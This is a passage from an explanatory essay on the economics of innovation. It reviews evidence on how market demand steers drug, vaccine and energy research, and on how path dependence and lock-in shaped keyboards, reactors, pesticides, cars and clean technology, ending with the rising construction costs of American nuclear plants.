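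Acemoglu and Linn also checked whether scientific progress could explain the pattern. Their results hardly changed when they allowed for earlier approvals, years of life lost to each disease and federal research funding, or when they left out the fields where biotechnology firms were most active. When they gave each of 16 broad drug classes its own time trend, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to rule out zero. Leaving out antibiotics had a similar effect. Steady changes in scientific opportunity could therefore still explain part of the result.

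The paper's main estimates remove anything that affects all drugs in a given period, so they measure how research moves from one category to another, not its overall pace. In a footnote, Acemoglu and Linn report that when they stopped removing these common changes, the response to a 1% larger market fell to 0.22% for non-generic drugs and 0.41% for new active ingredients. They warn that other changes over time may have affected these lower figures. But we would expect such a drop if a growing market for heart drugs mostly attracts money and scientists from other kinds of drug research.

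*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) finds that doubling a market's expected revenue would bring only about 17% more new drugs, based on its preferred elasticity of 0.23. On average, it takes $2.5 billion of extra revenue to bring one more drug to market. The study uses sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 and counts only drugs with a new active ingredient. To isolate changes in demand, it uses population, national income and deaths from each group of diseases.

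The figure of 0.23 should be compared with Acemoglu and Linn's estimate of about 1, which is for actual market size, rather than their estimate of 4, which is for potential market size. The gap is still large. Dubois and colleagues suggest some reasons why the number of new drugs might grow more slowly than revenue. In a bigger market, more firms compete and lower their prices, some teams duplicate each other's work, and the easier discoveries run out.

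In the paper's simple model of competition, firms enter the market until no profit is left, so total revenue equals the number of drugs multiplied by the cost of developing each one. If that cost stayed the same, the number of drugs would rise in proportion to revenue. An elasticity of 0.23 therefore implies that a 10% rise in revenue raises the cost per drug by about 7.6%. The data do not show whether firms are paying for better drugs or having to spend more to find drugs of the same quality. The second possibility would fit the long fall in the number of drugs approved per dollar of research.

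Most of the earlier estimates that Dubois and colleagues reviewed are near 0.5. In one study, 1% more cancer patients led to 0.58% more chemotherapy regimens. Larger markets attract more drug development in all the studies, but the size of the effect varies greatly.

### Vaccines and the early stages of research

Governments can also change demand. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund to protect manufacturers of some vaccines against lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccination. The government wanted more people to use existing vaccines, but afterwards clinical trials of new vaccines against the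 same diseases also rose 2.5-fold.

The working-paper version, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, estimates that each extra dollar of annual revenue from a vaccine led to 5 or 6 cents of investment in developing it. The extra investment seems to have gone only into clinical trials, the last stage of research. There was no detectable increase in pre-clinical work or patents, which would have suggested that firms were looking for fundamentally new vaccines. Firms apparently paid to test candidates they already had.

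Later work on Medicare supports this. The scheme began to subsidise prescription drugs in 2006, under a programme called Part D. According to one estimate cited by Dubois and colleagues, early-stage clinical trials increased by 2.8% for every 1% that the programme added to a drug's market. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no causal effect on biomedical research in the decade after Part D began. The evidence from patents is mixed. Acemoglu and Linn found no relationship between drug patents and the size of the American market, but did find one with the combined market of rich countries five or ten years later. Demand clearly affects which treatments firms test, but its effect on the science that produces them is much less certain.

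### Energy prices and the cotton famine

Drug companies may be unusual, because they can aim large research departments at particular diseases, but evidence on energy comes from very different industries. Acemoglu and Linn describe a 1999 study by Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins of air conditioners sold by the American retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, engineers made the typical model much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, after energy prices had risen, they made it much more efficient while its cost barely changed.

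David Popp (2002) measured how energy prices affected patenting in eleven energy technologies, using American patents from 1970 to 1994. In the long run, a 1% rise in energy prices increased these technologies' share of all patents by about 0.35%. At that rate, doubling prices would raise their share by about 27%. More than half of the effect appeared within five years. Popp also used patent citations to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors in each field. Fields with more useful knowledge also produced more patents, so the study supports both demand-pull and technology-push.

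Higher energy prices fit Hicks's account, in which an input becomes scarce and inventors find ways to use less of it. Walker Hanlon (2015) studied a case in which the market-size effect was stronger. Before the American Civil War, Britain bought more than three-quarters of its cotton from the United States. When the Union navy blockaded Southern ports in 1861, British mills turned to Indian cotton, which existing machines handled poorly because it had shorter fibres and contained more dirt and seeds.

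British inventors responded with machines for removing the seeds, cleaning the cotton and preparing the fibres for spinning. Patents in these areas rose during the war. Most of the effort went into making better use of Indian cotton, which had become relatively plentiful, rather than into saving scarce American cotton. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, as expected when its relative supply increased. It then recovered while the relative supply was still high, because the new machines had made Indian cotton more useful. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, skilled workers become more numerous and end up better paid.

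Hanlon's case strongly supports demand-pull, because a war on another continent had nothing to do with the state of British engineering. But the response also depended heavily on existing knowledge. Britain already had many skilled machine-makers, and they were adapting machines they understood well.

### Is need enough without scientific opportunity?

By the 1970s, many case studies seemed to show that demand was the main source of innovation. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the best-known of them in 1979 and found that most did not distinguish demand from need. These studies counted an innovation as demand-led if someone had recognised a need for it. But people have almost unlimited needs, and every successful product meets one of them, so nearly any successful innovation would count as demand-led.

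Economists define demand as how much people would buy at each price. A demand-pull explanation requires evidence that demand changed and that invention changed as a result. Higher sales are not enough to show that demand changed, because sales also rise when a better production process lowers the price.

Mowery and Rosenberg also argued that need cannot explain when inventions appear. Rosenberg had already pointed out in 1974 that people had wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries, but doctors could not develop effective treatments until bacteriology had shown what caused the diseases. Mowery and Rosenberg thought that innovation needs both a market and a technical opportunity, and that the studies had properly examined only one of them.

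The result can also depend on how far back a study goes. Project Hindsight, carried out for the US Defense Department in the 1960s, traced the research behind twenty weapons systems back roughly two decades. It found that nearly all of it had been done with a practical need in mind. TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation, went back about fifty years for five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, and found that about 70% of the key events came from research with no such application in mind.

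Acemoglu and Linn's model includes both demand and opportunity. New drugs for a disease arrive at the rate

n = δ × π − r

where π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, δ is the number of new drugs per dollar of research, and r is the interest rate. If the right-hand side is negative, nobody does any research. Suppose the profit is $100 million a year, the interest rate is 5%, and a new drug takes $500 million of research on average. Then n is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, or one new drug about every seven years. If the science is harder and a new drug takes $3 billion, n would be negative and no firm would try. Doubling the profit to $200 million would bring one new drug every 60 years. The same increase in demand can therefore have a large effect in one field and almost none in another.

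The later studies answer much of the 1979 critique. They measure spending and prices instead of need, and they use changes in demand that had little to do with science, such as a baby boom, a public insurance decision or a naval blockade. They also show that invention changed after demand did, or shortly before if firms could see the change coming.

These studies do not show that demand matters more than opportunity. Acemoglu and Linn's method removes all permanent differences between drug categories, including how hard the science is, so it can show what happens when the market for heart drugs grows, but not why heart drugs have advanced further than dementia drugs. Popp's study comes closest to measuring both demand and opportunity, and he found that both were important.

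Demand can lead a company to develop a discovery it made by accident. Dubois and colleagues quote a 2009 newspaper report about Ardea Biosciences, a small American company that found by chance that an AIDS drug it was developing might treat gout. Gout was becoming more common as Americans grew older and heavier, and the company hoped for sales of $1 billion a year, so it shifted its focus to gout.

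The evidence is therefore strongest for a modest version of demand-pull, in which demand determines which of the things science has already made possible get developed. It doesn't address part of the singularity argument, because Good and Vinge described a process that keeps creating new technical opportunities, while most of these experiments test how firms use existing ones.

### What markets leave out

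If research follows spending, it will neglect people who have little to spend. Between 1975 and 1999, companies brought 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients to market. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues (2002) found that only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which accounted for more than a tenth of the world's burden of disease. Michael Kremer, who had proposed the population model of 1993, argued that drug companies do too little research on malaria because most people who catch it cannot pay much for a cure. He recommended that governments create a market, for example by promising to buy an effective vaccine if one is developed.

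Malaria drugs would work equally well in rich and poor countries, but a crop variety bred for one place may do badly in another. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry compared where crop pests and diseases occur with where plant breeders do their research. Breeders concentrate on the pests found in rich countries that do a lot of research. Maize seed designed to resist the American corn rootworm, for instance, is not much help to an African farmer whose problem is the maize stalk borer. Countries whose pests differ more from those of the leading research countries adopt fewer new varieties and produce less. Moscona and Sastry estimate that this mismatch explains 15 to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

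Similar differences exist within rich countries. Xavier Jaravel (2019) used scanner data from American shops between 2004 and 2015 and found that prices rose about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones, a gap of about 7% over eleven years. The number of well-off households was growing, so firms introduced more products for them, and the extra competition held down prices in the same categories. To check that demand was the cause, Jaravel used changes in the age and income of the population, much as Acemoglu and Linn had done. Where these changes made a market grow faster, firms introduced more products and prices fell relative to other goods.

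Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) found that companies also neglect cancer treatments that take a long time to test, even when patients would pay for them. A trial has to last long enough to show whether a treatment helps people live longer. Researchers followed the typical patient for 12.8 months in one trial for prostate cancer that had spread, and for 9.1 years in another for prostate cancer that had not.

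Patents last for twenty years from the date of filing, and companies usually file before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. American law restores some of the lost time, but Acemoglu and Linn note that the extension is limited to five years and cannot bring protection after approval above fourteen. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer developing drugs for patients who are likely to die soon, because those trials can be shorter. Budish and his co-authors found many more trials for cancers with low survival rates than for early-stage cancers or prevention.

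The urgent needs of the sickest patients could explain part of this pattern, but the length of trials is a more likely explanation. The pattern was much weaker for blood cancers, where researchers can use blood and bone-marrow tests to see whether a treatment is working instead of waiting for survival data. Budish and his co-authors estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

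### Why paying demand differs from social value

A company's profit from an invention can differ from the invention's value to society in several ways. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu concentrates on how fields differ in their side effects on other people and in how far firms can charge above cost. An engine designer, for example, is not paid for reducing pollution that drivers do not pay for. A company that automates a job saves the whole wage, but if the worker cannot find another job that pays as well, part of that saving is the worker's loss rather than a gain to society.

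The gap between an invention's value and what its inventor receives affects the direction of research only if it differs between fields. If every inventor received the same small share of the value, there would be too little research overall, but the balance between fields could still be right. If inventors in some fields receive a larger share, research moves towards those fields.

Acemoglu's earlier formula suggests how large the shift could be. Suppose that machines for skilled workers earn their inventors 20% more than machines for unskilled workers, for reasons unrelated to their value to society. This has the same effect on the choice of research as raising η by 20%, so it multiplies the ratio of technologies by 1.2^σ. The ratio rises by about 10% if σ is 0.5 and by about 58% if σ is 2.5. A small difference in profit can therefore distort research more when it is easier to replace one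 kind of worker with the other.

Health care complicates this further because the patient is often not the payer. Dubois and colleagues point out that insurers and national health systems usually decide which drugs to buy, and that the prices they negotiate may be a poor guide to what a drug is worth to patients. They also warn against treating the number of new drugs as a measure of benefit. The first effective drug for a disease may help far more people than a later one that is just different enough to get its own patent.

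The vaccine policies had both outcomes. For several of the diseases, Finkelstein judged the extra research socially wasteful, although the amounts were small. But for one disease, the new research brought greater benefits than getting more people to use the existing vaccine, which had been the policy's aim.

Acemoglu combined estimates of how strongly research responds to profit with rough figures for side effects and profit margins. He concluded that the distortions could be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy, and that correcting them could bring large benefits, though he calls this evidence suggestive. The social costs and benefits are much harder to estimate than the response of research to profit, and a government that wanted to redirect research would have to estimate both.

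## How does an early choice of technology become hard to reverse?

Many technologies become cheaper, more reliable or more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Engineers learn from machines already in service, and repairers and suppliers adapt their businesses to them. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. A railway gains more from using a gauge if more of the lines it connects to already use it. Increasing returns can make a small early lead permanent, whereas in the standard model of directed research, early choices have no lasting effect.

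### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) contains the best-known model of this process. In this model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each picks the technology worth more to them at that moment. They cannot wait or switch later.

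There are two types of user, R and S, in equal numbers. R-users prefer technology A and S-users prefer technology B, but both value a technology more if more people have already adopted it. In the example below, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | 10 + 0.1 × n_A | 8 + 0.1 × n_B |
| S-user | 8 + 0.1 × n_A | 10 + 0.1 × n_B |

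The first R-user chooses A, which is worth 10 to them, over B, which is worth 8. Each adopter by which B leads reduces A's advantage of 2 by 0.1, so R-users switch to B once it leads by more than 20 adopters. For example, if A has 100 adopters and B has 121, an R-user values A at 20 and B at 20.1. Likewise, S-users switch to A once it leads by more than 20 adopters.

Until then, everyone follows their own taste. Who arrives next depends on small events, such as whose old machine breaks first, so A's lead rises or falls by one as if by coin toss. Eventually one technology gets 21 adopters ahead. This takes 441 adopters on average, at which point the market could be split 231 to 210.

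If B is ahead, every later user chooses B, whatever their type, and each choice increases the lead. When B leads by 231 adopters to 210, an R-user gains only 0.1 by choosing B, so a subsidy slightly larger than that would keep R-users with A. After another 1,000 adopters, B is worth 131.1 to an R-user and A is still worth 31, so the subsidy would have to exceed 100. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, Arthur (1983) warned that governments would find it hard to keep both technologies in use, because a small subsidy would have no effect and a large one would drive out the leader.

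The same users, arriving in a different order, could have made A the winner. Someone who knew everything about costs and tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. This is true only under increasing returns, when adoption makes a technology more attractive. If adoption makes it less attractive, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because the best dam sites are taken, users move to whichever technology is behind and the two share the market.

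Demand still affects the odds. When the two types are equally common, A's chance of winning is

L_R / (L_R + L_S)

where L_R is the lead that B needs to win over R-users, and L_S is the lead that A needs to win over S-users. Both are 21 in the example, so A's chance is one half. If R-users valued A at 12 instead of 10, L_R would be 41 and A's chance would rise to 66%.

Unequal numbers of users matter even more. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the standard formula for such random walks, which implies that A wins about 70% of the time if 51% of users are R-users, and more than 98% of the time if 55% are. But if each earlier adopter added 1 to a technology's value instead of 0.1, a lead of 3 would cause lock-in, and a 55% majority would give A only a 65% chance of winning. Accidents therefore matter most when demand is evenly divided or returns to adoption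 are very strong.

Lock-in can also leave everyone with the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all users are alike, and the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. B improves faster with use and would be better after about thirty adoptions, but each person chooses what is better today, so nobody starts using B.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed between 1867 and 1873. Its metal typebars swung up to strike the underside of the paper and tended to jam when a typist pressed keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington put the machine into production.

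QWERTY had only a small lead at first. David estimated that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the beginning of the 1880s. Rival machines soon appeared, some of which had no typebars to jam. The "Ideal" keyboard had ten letters in its home row that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

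David's explanation has three parts. First, a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keyboard, and knowing a keyboard was worth more to a typist if many offices had it. Second, training and hiring therefore became cheaper for the most common layout. Third, touch typing had begun on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s, and typists could not easily relearn it on another. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

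The story suggests a costly error only if a better keyboard was available. David's main evidence was the layout that August Dvorak, an education professor, patented in the 1930s. He cited wartime experiments by the US Navy, in which typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard gained enough speed to cover the cost of their training within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*, the two economists described problems with a Navy study that compared QWERTY with Dvorak's keyboard. In that study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved by 75%, while eighteen given more training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, and the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Liebowitz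 and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start by itself cut the measured QWERTY improvement by almost half. They also reported a claim that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, had run the experiment himself.

Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who continued to practise on QWERTY. Strong may not have been neutral either. A contributor to *Dvorak keyboard*, a discussion on an internet message board, quotes a 1949 letter in which Strong said he opposed buying the new keyboards. A forum post is weak evidence of bias, and later tests also found little advantage in switching. In one from 1973, also described in Reason, six typists were 2.6% faster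 after 104 hours of retraining. At that rate, they would need about 4,000 hours of typing, or two years of full-time work, to recover the time spent on training.

These tests show that experienced typists had little reason to switch, which David's theory also predicts. They provide less evidence about which keyboard would suit a beginner. Dvorak's own studies of beginners compared pupils of different ages in different schools, so they do not settle that question. Analyses of hand and finger movements found a difference of at most a few per cent between the keyboards.

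QWERTY was also less accidental than David's account suggests. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) counted how often the letters of neighbouring typebars occur together in the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. There were 146 such pairs with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout, so Dvorak's would have jammed far more often on the early machines. Kay had earlier found strong support for David and Arthur in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011). The two findings are compatible if Sholes made a sensible choice for a machine with typebars and the layout survived after the typebars had gone.

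### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the dispute over path dependence comes from using the term for several different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995).

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. A country that drives on the left has no reason to regret it if driving on the right would have been equally good. In the second degree, people later discover that another choice would have been better, but they could not have known this at the time. In the third degree, people fail to take a better alternative that is known and achievable, either at the time of the choice or later.

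David treated QWERTY as third-degree path dependence because he believed that retraining would pay for itself within days. The evidence supports the first degree, or perhaps the second if Dvorak's layout is slightly better for people learning to type. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) later defined path dependence as a property of processes that are contingent and cannot be reversed. By that definition, the keyboard layout can be path dependent even if choosing it was not a mistake.

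Liebowitz and Margolis argued that third-degree path dependence should be rare because someone can usually profit by preventing it. In Arthur's second example, the owner of technology B could sell it at a loss to the first thirty users and recover the money from later ones. The owner of A could do the same, but would have less to gain because B is worth more in a large market. Users who expected many others to adopt B might also choose it from the start. Arthur's 1989 paper had concluded, however, that expectations can strengthen lock-in if people expect the wrong technology to win.

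The contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders supports the critics. Sony launched Betamax in the United States in 1975 and had the market almost to itself for two years. RCA then began to sell VHS recorders, whose larger cassettes could hold more tape. They recorded for four hours, compared with two for Betamax, and outsold it within months. VHS overcame Betamax's early lead because buyers wanted longer recordings, though people often cite it as an inferior technology that won through luck. The case is therefore first-degree path dependence at most.

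According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran a laboratory experiment in 2009 to test whether people in an artificial market would keep using an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. But participants in a laboratory do not have years of training or expensive machinery to abandon.

Third-degree path dependence is also hard to prove because of how Liebowitz and Margolis defined it. They do not count an outcome as a mistake if millions of people would benefit from changing together but the cost of organising them is greater than the benefit. This is reasonable for judging whether a government should step in. But the early choice is no less important, because a different one might have left everyone better off without any need to reorganise.

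### Reactors, pesticides and early cars

The economist Robin Cowan's 1990 history of nuclear reactors describes an early choice with much larger consequences. In the 1950s engineers had several promising designs, which used different materials to carry away heat and slow down neutrons. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose one that used ordinary ("light") water for both. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it drew on the Navy's work.

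In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water nuclear power stations at fixed prices and lost large sums on them. These sales gave the design far more users and operating experience than its rivals. France switched from its own gas-cooled design to light water at the end of the decade, though Canada continued with heavy-water reactors. Light water remained the usual choice even after nuclear construction declined.

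Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a superior technology to sell at a loss at first to win later customers. Selling at a loss can also spread a technology whose merits nobody knows. Cowan argued that light water may not have been the best design for power stations, where a reactor does not have to be small enough for a submarine. But the other designs never received as much money or use, so no one can be sure. The case is plausibly second-degree path dependence, and it is third-degree only if governments should have known to test more designs before committing themselves.

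In Cowan's 1991 model, each trial of a technology improves it and reveals how good it is, but later users get much of the benefit. Individual buyers therefore experiment too little and may settle on the wrong technology. Liebowitz and Margolis classed this as a claim of third-degree path dependence, because a planner who took later users into account could do better.

Chemical pest control comes closer to being an avoidable mistake. Cowan and Philip Gunby (1996) compared it with integrated pest management, in which farmers rely on the pests' natural enemies, change when and how they plant, and spray only when necessary. Cheap synthetic insecticides such as DDT spread quickly after the Second World War, but they also killed many of these natural enemies, so a farmer who stopped spraying could lose much of the next crop. Spray drifting from neighbouring fields made it even harder for one farmer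 to stop alone.

The habit of spraying grew stronger as farmers, advisers and chemical companies learned more about it, while integrated methods needed detailed local research that few people had done. Nobody owned these methods the way a company owns a patented machine, so nobody could profit by subsidising the first farmers to try them.

Farmers often switched only when the chemicals stopped working. Cotton growers in Texas, for example, took up integrated pest management after insects became resistant to the available sprays. Continued heavy spraying was third-degree path dependence where a better alternative was known and neighbours could have adopted it together. It was only second-degree before farmers knew about resistance and the damage to other insects.

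Steam, electric and petrol cars were all serious contenders in the early car industry. The American census of 1900 counted 1,681 steam, 1,575 electric and 936 petrol cars made that year. Arthur suggested that petrol had gained its decisive lead between 1896 and 1898 through one or two temporarily better designs, but this is hard to reconcile with petrol's third place in the census.

Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen (2021) gave chance a smaller role in the defeat of electric cars. They used data on tens of thousands of American car models to study why manufacturers chose electric or petrol engines. Electric cars did better where the electricity supply was more developed, but most of the country had no supply when the industry was growing fastest. Petrol was easy to carry and sell almost anywhere. Taalbi and Nielsen estimated that if electricity had spread fifteen or twenty years earlier, most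 manufacturers would have chosen electric cars.

Petrol was a reasonable choice given the electricity network of the time, and few people were thinking about the climate. The choice is therefore an example of second-degree path dependence if electric cars would have been better in the long run. It would be third-degree only if someone had known then that building the network sooner was worth the cost. The study also shows that the process need not start with a small event. Electricity companies made large, deliberate decisions about where to build, although they were not trying to decide the future of the car.

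### From choosing technologies to inventing them

In Arthur's model, users choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, but the model leaves out the research behind the improvements. Giovanni Dosi gave an account of that research in 1982, adapting the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists usually work on problems defined by a shared paradigm. For Dosi, a technological paradigm is a shared view of which problems matter, which scientific principles to use and which materials to work with. A technological trajectory is the path of improvement that engineers follow within that paradigm.

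Engineers working on the petrol engine, for instance, can trade power against fuel consumption, weight and cost. A better engine improves this trade-off, and engineers can see from its remaining faults what to work on next. Dosi thought this focus on improving one design makes research productive but also leads engineers to overlook alternatives. Their training, test equipment and suppliers all fit the existing approach, much as some AI research now depends on particular chips.

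Prices can influence engineers' choices within a technological trajectory without moving them to another one. If fuel becomes expensive, they may design a more economical petrol engine instead of an electric motor. Dosi's account explains why past work guides later work, but not when that influence will be strong enough to overcome a change in demand.

In a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous, researchers choose whether to improve a clean technology or a dirty one. Each successful invention improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so it adds more to an advanced machine than to a less advanced one. This gives the advanced sector an advantage in addition to the price and market-size effects.

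If research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is approximately

(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α) × (ε − 1))

A_c and A_d are the levels of clean and dirty technology, α is the share of production costs that goes to machines, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' goods. The formula leaves out a small term for the current period's inventions. If α is one third and the clean technology is half as advanced as the dirty one, the results depend heavily on ε.

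| ε | Profit from clean research relative to dirty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

When ε is above one, the two outputs are substitutes and research favours the sector that is already ahead. Most buyers do not mind whether their electricity comes from coal or sunlight, so they buy the cheaper kind, and the larger market attracts more research. If coal technology starts far enough ahead, all the research goes into coal and the gap keeps growing.

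When ε is below one, the outputs are complements and research shifts toward the sector that lags behind. Better engines, for example, make better brakes more valuable, because a faster car needs both. The lagging sector's output is scarce, and its high price outweighs the advantage of building on the other sector's more advanced technology. An early lead therefore tends to shrink instead of becoming locked in, as it does when the outputs are substitutes.

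In the model's example, where ε is 3, a government would have to multiply the profit from clean research by about 2.5 to make researchers switch to it. If clean technology then improved by 2% a year and dirty technology stood still, clean technology would catch up in 35 years. After that, clean research would be more profitable even without government support. If the government waited ten years while dirty technology improved by 2% a year, catching up would take 45 years after the policy began, instead of 35.

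Acemoglu and his co-authors found that temporary support for clean technology can be enough to cause a permanent switch from dirty technology if the outputs of the two are good enough substitutes. The same substitutability is also what locks in dirty technology. They recommended a carbon tax as well as research subsidies, because a subsidy does not charge anyone for today's pollution. If people know about the pollution and have a workable remedy but fail to act, the result is third-degree path dependence.

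### Evidence from car patents

Aghion and four co-authors tested this idea on the car industry in 2016. They examined patents by about 3,400 companies and individual inventors, using data up to 2005. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those for the internal combustion engine as dirty. Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because taxes do, and companies sell in different places. The researchers therefore used the countries where each company sought patents to estimate which fuel prices mattered most to it.

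A 10% higher fuel price led to about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. This supports the earlier evidence on energy prices and also shows companies switching technologies, a larger change than making the same technology more efficient.

Companies that already had more patents in clean or dirty technology also produced more new patents of the same kind. Nearby inventors had a similar influence. A company might have a lasting talent for one kind of engine, which would make its past patents predict its later ones without causing them. The researchers adjusted for this using each company's record from before the main study period, though no such adjustment can remove every difference.

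Path dependence worked against clean cars because the industry had accumulated far more knowledge about combustion engines. In a simulation, fuel prices would have had to rise by about 40% for knowledge about clean cars to overtake knowledge about combustion engines in roughly fifteen years. Higher fuel prices could therefore overcome the industry's past, but only if the increase were large and lasting, which many voters would dislike.

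### How solar power and electric cars escaped

Solar panels and modern electric cars have since progressed faster than the long history of fossil fuels might suggest. One reason is that their inventors could use technology from other fields, while clean-technology researchers in the 2012 model build only on earlier clean technology. Solar cells came from research on semiconductors. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for portable electronics, and Tesla's first car, launched in 2008, used thousands of cells of the type found in laptops.

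These technologies also found customers for whom the dominant alternative was useless or inconvenient. Satellites could not run on coal, so from the late 1950s space agencies were willing to pay very high prices for solar cells. Remote telephone equipment and pocket calculators later provided other small markets. In Arthur's terms, such customers value the lagging technology so highly that they choose it even though the leader is more popular.

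Solar power needed large markets to become cheap. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time cumulative production has doubled. At that rate, a hundredfold fall in price takes about 21 doublings, or a more than millionfold increase in cumulative production. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) describes how several countries contributed to this growth. American public research developed the early technology, Japan subsidised rooftop panels, Germany created a large market, and Chinese companies learned to manufacture panels on a very large scale.

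A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. By the mid-2010s, German electricity consumers were paying more than €20 billion a year in surcharges for renewable power, much of it for solar. They paid much more per panel than buyers in other countries did later, after prices had fallen. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a technology to subsidize early users in a similar way, but in Germany the public paid the subsidy and could not recover the money from later adopters.

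Electric cars needed support for longer than laptop batteries did. In 1990 California adopted a rule requiring manufacturers to sell some zero-emission cars from the 1998 model year, but it postponed that first requirement and weakened the rule several times. Norway exempted electric cars from heavy purchase taxes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated that Chinese government support for the industry totaled about $230 billion between 2009 and 2023.

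By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. Battery prices had fallen by roughly 90% since 2010. The obstacle Taalbi and Nielsen identified had largely gone, because most buyers already had electricity at home. Public chargers still cost money, and drivers who cannot charge at home depend on them, much as the first motorists depended on finding petrol.

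## Can regulation and public opposition halt or redirect a technology?

California's zero-emission rule pushed carmakers towards electric cars before many buyers wanted them. More often, people credit or blame regulation for stopping a technology. That claim is hard to test, because a technology that stalls has usually also proved expensive or attracted few customers, and regulation may be one reason for the expense. Nuclear power, supersonic flight and genetically modified crops are useful cases because government policy towards them has varied by place and over time.

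### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants became much slower and more expensive to build within about ten years. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 prices, and that those begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

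These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if construction took one night. Delay adds interest, so the real difference is larger. If a utility borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly over the construction period, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a five-year project and about 80% to the cost of a fourteen-year one.

Regulators added many safety and environmental requirements for nuclear plants in the 1970s, and often applied them to plants already half built, so crews had to tear out finished work. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that changing requirements had quadrupled the cost of a plant. He reported that over the 1970s the requirements increased the steel needed for a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. If Cohen was right about the total, extra materials can explain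 only a small part of the increase, and most of it came from extra labour, redesign and delay.

The cost of building American nuclear plants had been rising for years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, to which many accounts date the industry's troubles. Charles Komanoff, a critic of the industry, calculated in 1981 that the real cost of new nuclear plants had risen by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants, which also faced stricter pollution rules. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, reports that costs soared after the accident for the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet.

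Reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident. Utilities had planned for electricity use to grow by about 7% a year, as it had in the 1960s, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew at less than half that rate. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Weak demand can explain much of this, although long construction times also made it riskier to order a plant based on a forecast.

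France and South Korea help separate the effect of regulation on costs from that of the technology itself, because both built reactors derived from American light-water designs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. (Nordhaus here is Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, not the economist William Nordhaus.) French costs rose much more slowly than American ones, and South Korean costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and the late 2000s.

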